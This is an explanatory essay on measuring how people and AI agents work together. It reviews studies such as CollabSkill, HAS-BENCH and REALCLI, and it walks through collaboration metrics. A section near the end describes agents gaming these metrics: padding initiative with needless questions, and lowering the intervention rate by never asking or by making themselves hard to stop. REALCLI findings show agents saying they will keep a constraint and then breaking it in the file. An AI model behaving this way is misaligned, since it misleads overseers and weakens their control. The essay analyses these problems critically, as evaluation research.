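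In this newer analysis, teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This fits the case for dividing the work according to what each party needs from the others. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for how many they tested, and they treat the result as an idea for future experiments.

AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong figures, but two models can make the same mistake.

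### An agent in place of a colleague

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an agent that acts on shared work. They recruited 2,234 people online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each person with either another participant or an agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Both partners could exchange messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace, but the agent couldn't submit a finished ad. Ju and Aral didn't tell people whether their partner was an agent until after the 40-minute session, though about 95 per cent of those with an agent had worked it out.

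People working with an agent submitted 50 per cent more ads each than people working with a human partner. Other participants rated the text of the ads made with the agent 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images 0.14 points lower. The ads made with the agent were also more alike, which could matter to a firm that wants a range of ideas.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team didn't differ significantly in the share of viewers who clicked, the cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. Better text was associated with slightly more clicks, but the agent's advantage in text was too small to make much difference.

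The 50 per cent figure measures output per person. Judging by the total number of ads, a person with an agent made about 5.8 ads and a human pair made about 7.7, or about 3.9 per person. A human pair therefore made more ads than one person with an agent, but two people with an agent each would have made about 11.6. Part of the gap may come from the rules, which required both members of a human pair to confirm each submission.

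This experiment shows what happens when an agent replaces a colleague. It provides none of the three comparisons, since neither the people nor the agent worked alone. Someone with no partner might have made just as many ads, because they would have had nobody to consult.

People who worked with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages and made 73 per cent fewer edits of their own, and the agent did about 58 per cent of the text editing. Their ads got higher ratings when more of their messages were about the task. Human pairs who sent more sociable messages made more ads. Ju and Aral didn't control how people talked to their partners, so they can't tell whether the talk affected the work or the other way round.

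### Ranking agents by how their teams perform

The Collaborative Gym workspace let researchers compare an agent working with a person to the same kind of agent working alone. Shao, Wang and colleagues' *CollabSkill* (2026), which shares two researchers with that project, lists it among the studies that found better results from collaboration than from full automation. But Collaborative Gym's tasks were much simpler than real office work, and it didn't separate the agent's contribution from the person's. Collaboration in that workspace doesn't always help, either. Kotalwar and colleagues found that adding simulated partners without any coordination led to process loss.

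For *CollabSkill*, researchers hired 93 freelancers in the United States with an average of 9.6 years' experience in their occupations. The freelancers completed 386 sessions on 165 tasks that matched their backgrounds, in fields such as law, consulting and banking. One task was to prepare a workbook with a detailed itinerary for a trip to Istanbul. In each session, a worker installed one of five agents, assigned at random, did the task with it and submitted the finished files. Two AI graders scored the files from 0 to 100.

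The researchers also ran three of the agents on the same tasks without a person. The team score in the table is a cautious estimate of what each agent contributes to a team, so only the agents' rankings can be compared between the team and solo scores.

| Agent | Estimated team score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
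| Manus | 71.2 | not tested |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The three agents that worked both alone and with people ranked in exactly the opposite order in the two settings. Codex also did better than Claude Code on three public tests of agents working alone, so the reversal between those two doesn't depend only on the researchers' own solo scores. Gemini CLI did best on one of those tests and worst on the other two.

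Claude Cowork and Claude Code used the same language model, so the difference between them probably comes from the interface. Claude Code runs in a terminal, where people type commands, while Cowork has a graphical interface for people who aren't programmers.

The workers' teams averaged 78.6 points per session, and the three agents tested alone averaged 78.2. That suggests adding a person brought little or no overall gain, although the team average includes two agents that nobody tested alone. The solo agents also had instructions that AI researchers had refined, while the workers wrote their own.

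Results varied widely between workers. Teams with a worker in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the agent alone 74 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for teams with a worker in the bottom quarter. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers estimated each person's skill from the same sessions. Each person had about four sessions, so some will have reached the top quarter through luck or easy tasks.

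The number of messages people sent the agent made no apparent difference to the score, but the content seems to have mattered. Sessions in which the worker said who the work was for averaged 84.7 points, compared with 68.1 for the rest. Paul might get a better draft by mentioning that the report is for a client who has never seen the sales data. This evidence is limited, though, because an AI model identified these behaviours in the logs, and some tasks may make it easier to name an audience.

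### Who gets the credit?

To separate the agent's contribution from the person's, Shao and colleagues adapted a method that online games use to rate players from team results. They treat the score y of a session as

y = s_A + s_H + ε,

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the person's skill and ε is noise. The model starts with an estimate of each skill and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. It revises both after every session.

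Suppose the model's estimates are 40 for an agent and 30 for Ines, with variances of 25 and 100. The noise has a variance of 75. The predicted score is therefore 70, but the pair gets 90.

1. The score is 90 − 70 = 20 points higher than expected.
2. The total variance is 25 + 100 + 75 = 200.
3. The agent gets 25 / 200 of the extra 20 points, or 2.5, so its estimate rises to **42.5**.
4. Ines gets 100 / 200 of them, or 10, so hers rises to **40**.

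The model attributes the remaining 7.5 points to noise. Ines gets four times as much credit as the agent because the estimate for her was less certain beforehand. Both estimates are now more certain, with variances of about 21.9 for the agent and 50 for Ines.

If Ines later does unexpectedly well with another agent, the model raises its estimate of her and lowers its estimate of the first agent. The model can therefore compare agents that worked with different people, if enough people worked with more than one agent.

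The model only adds two skills together, so it can't represent how well a particular person and agent work together. Suppose Ines scores 90 with a cautious agent and 70 with a fast one, while Paul scores 70 with the cautious agent and 90 with the fast one. The model would give both agents the same skill and predict 80 for every pair. The firm would conclude that it doesn't matter which agent each of them uses, when the right choice raises the score by 20 points per report.

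A separate term for each pair of a worker and an agent would fix this, but estimating it would take several sessions with the same pair. *CollabSkill* had 465 possible pairs and fewer sessions than that. The model also has no term for how well either party would do alone, so an agent's high ranking isn't evidence of complementarity.

### How far to trust the ranking

The two graders, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, were also among the agents being ranked, and Gemini CLI wrote the scoring criteria. The researchers used two graders to reduce the risk that a model would favour its own work, but Codex, another ranked agent, was not a grader. Gemini CLI's first place among the solo agents is therefore hard to take at face value.

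In a check of 135 pieces of work, the automatic scores correlated reasonably well with scores based on official criteria (r = 0.66, or 0.72 without three outliers). But they could easily misrank agents that are only a few points apart.

The model also underestimates the uncertainty in its ranking. It gives a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code. Yet when the researchers repeatedly drew a random sample of the sessions and recalculated the ranking, Cowork came first in only 71 per cent of the samples. Codex and Manus often swapped places.

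All five agents date from early 2026 or before, and newer models have appeared since. Claude Code, for instance, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on a version of GPT-5.2. The agents' ranking may be quite different now, so the more lasting result is that an agent's score when working alone may be a poor guide to how well people do with it.

People's impressions of the agents weren't a reliable guide to how much the agents helped them, either. Workers in the lower half for estimated skill got the least out of the agents, yet their trust in agents rose by about one point on a seven-point scale after the sessions, perhaps because they had started with lower expectations. Trust rose by less than 0.2 points among workers in the upper half.

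### When the agent does better alone

As an agent improves, a person who checks its work has fewer mistakes to correct and more good work to spoil. Suppose the agent is right in a share a of cases. The person corrects a share q of its mistakes but also changes a share w of its right answers to wrong ones. The team is then right in a share

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)q

of cases. It does better than the agent alone only if (1 − a)q is greater than aw. The table shows what happens with someone who corrects half of the agent's mistakes and spoils 2 per cent of its right answers.

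| Agent alone | Team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.4% | +8.4 |
| 95% | 95.6% | +0.6 |
| 99% | 97.5% | −1.5 |

The person is equally careful in every row, but once the agent is right more than about 96 per cent of the time, their checking does more harm than good.

This calculation assumes that the person checks every case. If Paul only chooses the sales file and leaves the totals to the agent, he can improve the result as long as he is better at choosing files, even if the agent is better on average. Complementarity may therefore last longer when people and agents divide the work than when people check everything the agent does. But the agent may eventually become better at choosing files too.

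One could argue that Paul shouldn't take part if the agent writes better reports without him, since the client needs a good report and Paul could spend the time on something else. Vaccaro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the average system in their 2024 analysis. If only measured performance counts, using the person or the AI alone would have been better. This argument is most persuasive when mistakes hurt other people. For example, if a hospital's agent missed fewer tumours without a doctor's corrections, those corrections would harm patients.

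The other answer is that people's participation can be part of what makes a result good. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that testing AI alone against people alone steers developers towards replacing people. They want researchers to ask how much better people can achieve their goals with AI, and count learning and a sense of control among the results. On this view, Paul's firm would lose something if he stopped writing reports, even if every report got better. Many workers also want to keep some decisions for themselves.

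Kulveit and colleagues would still test agents alone, since screening them this way takes little effort. They would then use simulated partners during development and real people before deployment. They acknowledge that a self-driving car has to be safe by itself, even though it shares the road with human drivers. They argue that careful experimental design can make tests with people reproducible, even though people vary. *CollabSkill* offers another way to handle this variation, by estimating each person's skill instead of averaging over everyone.

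The second answer can become an excuse for bad work if nobody says how much Paul's participation lowers the quality of the reports. Suppose they average 78 points with him and 80 without him. The firm might reasonably accept that loss to keep somebody who can recognise a bad report, but it should know that the client bears part of it. If the difference were 20 points, the client would have good reason to object.

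The two answers conflict less if Paul doesn't have to take part in every step. An agent's solo score measures how well it does a task someone else has chosen and described. It doesn't show that the agent should decide what the client needs to know or whether the report is ready to send. Paul could leave all the tables and most of the writing to the agent and still make those two decisions.

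## What should be measured besides the result?

Suppose Paul's firm tries two agents and gets equally good reports with both. The firm can't choose between them by their results, but one agent may still be much better to work with.

A good report can also be luck. If the agent can't tell the final sales file from an old draft and picks one at random each week, it has a one in eight chance of being right three weeks in a row, and the firm would then see three good reports. If the firm also recorded whether the agent had checked which file was final, it would notice the risk in the first week.

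The result doesn't show who did the work, either. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, point out that a team can succeed while one member does everything and the others idle. They tested teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents, without people, in a role-playing game. A language model worked backwards from the action that completed a task to find which earlier actions had made it possible. In one example, 12 of 27 actions (44 per cent) had contributed.

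The best model's average share was 0.32, which Shu and colleagues take to mean that less than a third of all actions contributed. But they count every failed task as 0. The model succeeded in 52 per cent of tasks, so its average in those was about 0.62. The measure would also fail to detect an idle colleague in the folder. Idling lowers the share in the game because every agent has to act in each round. Ines could do nothing without affecting it.

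Other losses don't appear in the report. Its readers can't see that Ines lost fifteen minutes, and her skill at working out totals may decline for a year before anyone notices.

### Who takes the initiative

*Initiative entropy* measures how evenly the parties share the initiative. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, adopt it from the Collaborative Gym project. If pᵢ is party i's share of the initiative events, such as proposing a step or asking a question, the normalised value for N parties is

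H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N.

It is 0 if one party takes all the initiative and 1 if everyone takes the same amount. Suppose the agent starts 8 exchanges and Paul starts 2. With logarithms to base 2, log N is 1, so

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72.

The value would be the same if Paul started 8 and the agent 2, although Paul's experience would be very different. The value also depends on how many members are counted. If Ines joins the team but starts nothing, H falls to 0.72 / log₂ 3, or 0.46, though nobody has changed what they do.

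An even split of initiative isn't a goal in itself. If Paul has told the agent exactly how to update nine tables, it should just update them, and a more even split might only mean that it keeps making him repeat himself. If neither of them knows yet what the client wants, both should probably be making suggestions. In Wu and colleagues' coding tasks, success rose from 52 to 64 per cent when the person also volunteered information, while initiative entropy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76.

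### How often people step in, and how well the agent uses it

The *human intervention rate* is the share of all steps that people take. It is easy to compute from a log, but a one-word answer counts the same as an hour of repairs. The rate also depends on how finely the log divides the agent's work. If Paul takes 5 steps and the agent takes 15, the rate is 25 per cent. If the log splits the same agent work into 95 steps, the rate falls to 5 per cent, even though Paul does the same amount of work. Wu and colleagues give two rates for GPT-4.1 on coding tasks, 32 and 22 per cent.

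*Clarification quality* rates whether the agent's questions are precise, necessary and not repetitive, but it covers only the runs in which the agent asked something. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks need a question. An agent that asks one excellent question in 5 of those tasks and guesses in the other 35 still gets a perfect score. Wu and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent asked.

*Feedback utilisation* rates whether a person's feedback was usable and whether the agent acted on it. A low score can be the person's fault, because feedback such as "make it better" is too vague to be much use. An agent can also score high by carrying out a mistaken correction. In the coding tasks, this rating fell from 0.20 to 0.16 while the success rate rose, so it doesn't simply follow the result.

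Wu and colleagues also rate whether requests for permission are justified. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for its questions in the coding tasks but only 0.15 for its requests for permission, so a single rating for both would have hidden the difference.

### What HAS-BENCH found

The benchmark has 397 tasks in six fields. Each agent worked once without human help and once in an "equal partnership", in which it could ask a simulated person for information, feedback or permission. These are the success rates for GPT-4.1:

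| Field | Without help | With a simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 13% | 67% |
| Bargaining | 7% | 33% |
| Coding | 39% | 52% |
| Retail | 34% | 43% |
| Telecom | 2% | 9% |
| Airline | 16% | 10% |

Partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, gained nothing. All five models are old by late 2026, so their success rates matter less than how the help affected those rates.

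More human involvement didn't always help. When the simulated person also volunteered information at a fixed point, GPT-4.1 solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved there. Wu and colleagues found that the unhelpful information came too early or was distracting.

The kind of involvement mattered too, and a count of human steps can't capture it. In tasks with an unstated requirement, agents that could only ask questions completed 29 per cent of the tasks they had failed alone, while agents that could also ask for feedback and permission completed 21 per cent. In tasks with risky actions, letting the person approve or block them prevented every unauthorised action, while questions alone kept only 51 per cent of tasks safe.

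GPT-4.1 played the person and judged the work, and the two agents that gained most were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. They may have benefited from working with a similar model. Wu and colleagues repeated some tasks with three other models playing the person, which is a useful check but still uses language models in place of people.

### Multiplying success by collaboration

*REALCLI*, the benchmark for agents that work by typing commands, combines result and process in one number. Liu and colleagues multiply R, the share of tasks an agent completes with a user, by S, its score on the collaboration checklists:

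J = R × S.

Multiplying penalises an imbalance that an average would hide:

| | Task success | Collaboration | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

If the overall score is an average of task success and collaboration, an agent can make up for ignoring its user by finishing more tasks. Multiplying the two scores makes this harder, because extra success adds little to the total when collaboration is poor.

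Claude Opus 5 had the highest product of success rate and collaboration score in the benchmark, 37.6 per cent, with a success rate of 62.4 per cent and a collaboration score of 60.2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 49.5 per cent of the tasks but scored 17.1 per cent for collaboration, so its product was 8.5 per cent. An average would have given it 33.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the difference between task success and the product as a steep drop in performance, but some drop is inevitable because multiplying two percentages below 100 gives a result smaller than either.

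A firm also can't tell from the product how often a task goes well in both respects. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks and collaborates well in half of them. If these are the same tasks, half go well in both respects, and if they are different tasks, none do. The product is 0.25 in either case, so someone has to count the individual runs that went well in both.

Liu and colleagues found that in 91 per cent of successful runs, the agent still mishandled at least one situation that called for collaboration. The figure is high partly because each task contains six such situations. An agent that handles each one correctly two-thirds of the time will mishandle at least one in 91 per cent of runs, assuming the errors are independent.

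The individual checks are more informative than the total. When users changed their requirements several times in a row, agents followed the latest request in 98.8 per cent of cases, but kept to an earlier constraint in only 54.4 per cent and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3 per cent. When an agent broke an earlier constraint, the fault was usually in the finished file. In over half of those cases where the judge also checked the conversation, the agent had said everything it should have. For example, an agent might tell Paul it will keep the March figures, then use April's in the report.

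To catch this, about a third of the checklist items use evidence from the computer itself, and that evidence overrides the agent's claims. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 judges the items, and another model, GLM-5.3, plays the user. Both models are also ranked as agents, and Liu and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

### Measures from the log alone

A firm with no judge to rate every conversation could use its ordinary records. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, propose four such measures for an analyst and an agent who design charts together. The agent suggests a chart, the analyst accepts, rejects or changes it, and the agent remembers these decisions in later sessions. The measures are:

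- **Complementarity:** does the pair get a better result than either the analyst or the agent alone?
- **Intervention efficiency:** how many rejections and changes does the pair need to reach a given quality, and how much does each one improve the chart?
- **Appropriate reliance:** how often does the analyst accept bad suggestions and reject good ones?
- **Knowledge retention:** does the agent need fewer corrections from one session to the next?

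Li and Nakahara tested the measures on data from 1,567 production runs in a semiconductor factory, where the task was to find which sensors distinguish failed runs from good ones. The analyst was a program with settings for expertise, willingness to accept suggestions and tendency to explore. Because the researchers chose these settings, they knew roughly what each measure should show and could check whether it did.

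The measures responded as they should. As the researchers raised the analyst's willingness to accept suggestions from 0 to 1, the share of bad suggestions it accepted also rose from 0 to 1. With memory, the interventions needed per session fell from 2.18 to 0.70 over five sessions, while without memory they rose from 1.95 to 2.47. The no-memory condition is essential because the later sessions used different data and might have been easier.

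Complementarity was less robust. The pair beat both of its members in 35 per cent of the settings, all of them with an analyst who knew little. When the researchers gave more weight to the chart's readability, the figure rose to 67 per cent. Whether collaboration beats working alone can therefore depend on a weighting that somebody chose in advance.

Li and Nakahara say that nobody has yet tested whether the measures reveal anything useful about real analysts. Calling the measures "log-based" is also slightly misleading, because judging whether a suggestion was good requires an answer key. They derived theirs from a separate statistical analysis, and it was only a proxy for the true causes. Paul's firm has no answer key for a persuasive summary. It could still count his corrections each month, but the number might fall because the agent has learned, because the reports have become easier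 or because Paul has stopped checking.

### Can a simulated partner stand in for a person?

Researchers use simulated partners because testing with people is slow and expensive. Li and Nakahara ran 4,980 sessions in about three minutes. Liu and colleagues needed about 10,000 runs with a user, each lasting up to ten hours, because they tested every combination of model and software three times on each task. A simulated user can also give every agent the same information and raise the same difficulties.

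The same control makes these users unusually cooperative. The guide for Liu and colleagues' simulated user requires it to answer direct questions, and the software prevents it from ending the session normally while it still has information to pass on. Paul, by contrast, sometimes goes home without mentioning that the client has changed the deadline. In Wu and colleagues' equal partnership, the simulated person mostly waits for the agent to ask, and neither simulated user has a report of its own to finish.

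Simulated users are probably also too uniform, because one model usually simulates all of them. Wu and colleagues gave simulated users three different personalities in each field and kept the tasks and the agent the same. Success rates for the best and worst personalities differed by 63 percentage points in bargaining and 33 in research. The human share of the steps differed by no more than 4 points in any field. A benchmark with a single default personality could therefore report a success rate that holds for very few real people.

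This evidence comes mostly from how researchers design the simulations. Direct comparisons with people are rarer, and their results differ. In the household study by Chang and colleagues, robots completed more tasks with real people, who adapted to the robots' mistakes, than with simulated partners. A simulated partner may be more patient than a person but less resourceful, so we can't assume that simulations always overestimate how well an agent will work with people.

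A mixed design could use simulations for most tasks and real people for a random sample of them. The estimate for real people would then be

(simulated average on all tasks) + (real average − simulated average on the sample).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of 400 tasks with simulated partners. On a random 40 of these tasks, it succeeds in 78 per cent with simulated partners and 66 per cent with real people. The correction is −12 points, so its estimated success rate with real people is 68 per cent. With only 40 real sessions, the correction is uncertain by many points.

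Results from simulated users need a separate correction for each agent, because an agent that asks 30 questions per task may do very well with a tireless simulated user and badly with Paul. The sample of real users should include beginners and people who would rather not use an agent. Each person should work with more than one agent so that the firm doesn't credit an agent for a person's skill. Some people need to work with the agent for weeks, since the effects of lost practice won't show in an hour. If tests with people and simulations rank the agents differently, the firm should use the ranking from people.

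### Asking people, and watching what they do

Logs can't show whether Paul felt in control. Li and Nakahara recommend questionnaires for this, including the Creativity Support Index, measures of trust calibration, and NASA-TLX, on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Their test didn't use these questionnaires because its analyst was simulated and had no experience to report.

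Ines and Paul each need to fill in a questionnaire, because its value depends on who answers it. Their answers also need checking against behaviour, since in several earlier experiments people's trust or sense of being understood rose without a matching improvement in the work.

The National Academies committee recommends measuring quality and completion time together with other factors, including workload, awareness of the situation, trust, people's understanding of the system, communication, coordination and how well the team copes with surprises. It warns that researchers have produced many competing scales for trust and understanding without establishing which are reliable and valid.

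Some of these measures don't rely on opinions. The firm can test what Paul understands by asking him to predict which cells the agent will change, then comparing his answer with the cells it changes. The firm can also test how well he copes with a failure by stopping the agent halfway through a job and timing how long he takes to get the work going again.

Patterns of communication can also reveal a problem before the results do. The National Academies committee describes a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI system volunteered less information than human teammates. Over time, the people working with it volunteered less too, and the team's coordination suffered.

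### How an agent can game the measures

Developers who train an agent to raise a score may get whatever behaviour raises it most easily, such as the pointless handovers in Sheng and Paleja's cooking game.

Initiative entropy would be easy to inflate. Suppose Paul starts 8 exchanges and the agent starts 2. If the agent then interrupts Paul with six needless questions, each has started 8, and the value rises from 0.72 to the maximum of 1.

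Clarification quality should expose this, since unnecessary questions lower the score. But an agent can make a needless question sound important, and a judge who sees only the conversation may not know that the answer was in the folder. A stricter test is whether a different answer would have changed what the agent did. If it would have used the April file whatever Paul said, it had no reason to ask. The firm could also include some tasks in which the agent already has everything it needs, and count how many questions it asks.

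An agent can lower the human intervention rate by never asking questions or by making itself difficult to stop. So the firm should consider that rate alongside the number of harmful actions and the time people spend on repairs.

*REALCLI* has a 75 per cent threshold, so developers gain full credit by raising the share of cases an agent handles correctly from 74 to 76 per cent, but none by raising it from 10 to 70, even though the second improvement would help users far more.

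### A scorecard for two agents

Suppose Paul and Ines complete ten reports with agent A and ten similar ones with agent B. The numbers are illustrative.

| Over ten reports | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Reports finished on time | 10 | 10 |
| Initiative events (agent / people) | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| Initiative entropy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Human share of steps | 30 of 300 (10%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
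| Share of its questions that were necessary | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Share of the necessary questions that it asked | 9 of 30 (30%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Corrections it carried out properly | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Corrections in the first and last report | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| Tables it replaced while someone was using them | 10 | 1 |
| Paul's time on requests, checks and repairs | 200 minutes | 260 minutes |
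| Ines's time on answers and repairs | 150 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 (Paul / Ines) | 6 / 3 | 5 / 6 |

The agents' results are equal, and initiative entropy doesn't distinguish them. Agent A scores better on the human share of steps and on the quality of its questions only because it rarely asks. It guessed in 21 cases where it should have asked, compared with 6 for agent B.

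In these ten reports, the guesses turned out well or somebody repaired the damage in time, but that may not last. If each guess has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious error that nobody catches, the chance of getting through the next ten reports without one is 34 per cent with agent A (0.95²¹) and 74 per cent with agent B (0.95⁶).

Paul would choose agent A, which takes an hour less of his time. But it takes two hours more of Ines's, so together they spend 350 minutes on agent A and 290 on agent B. Agent B also needs fewer corrections over time, though the firm would have to test it without its memory to be sure that the reports hadn't just become easier.

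The choice could be different for documents that only Paul uses. Agent A couldn't disrupt Ines's work there, and Paul might reasonably accept a few more guesses to save an hour, provided he still checks anything that goes to the client.
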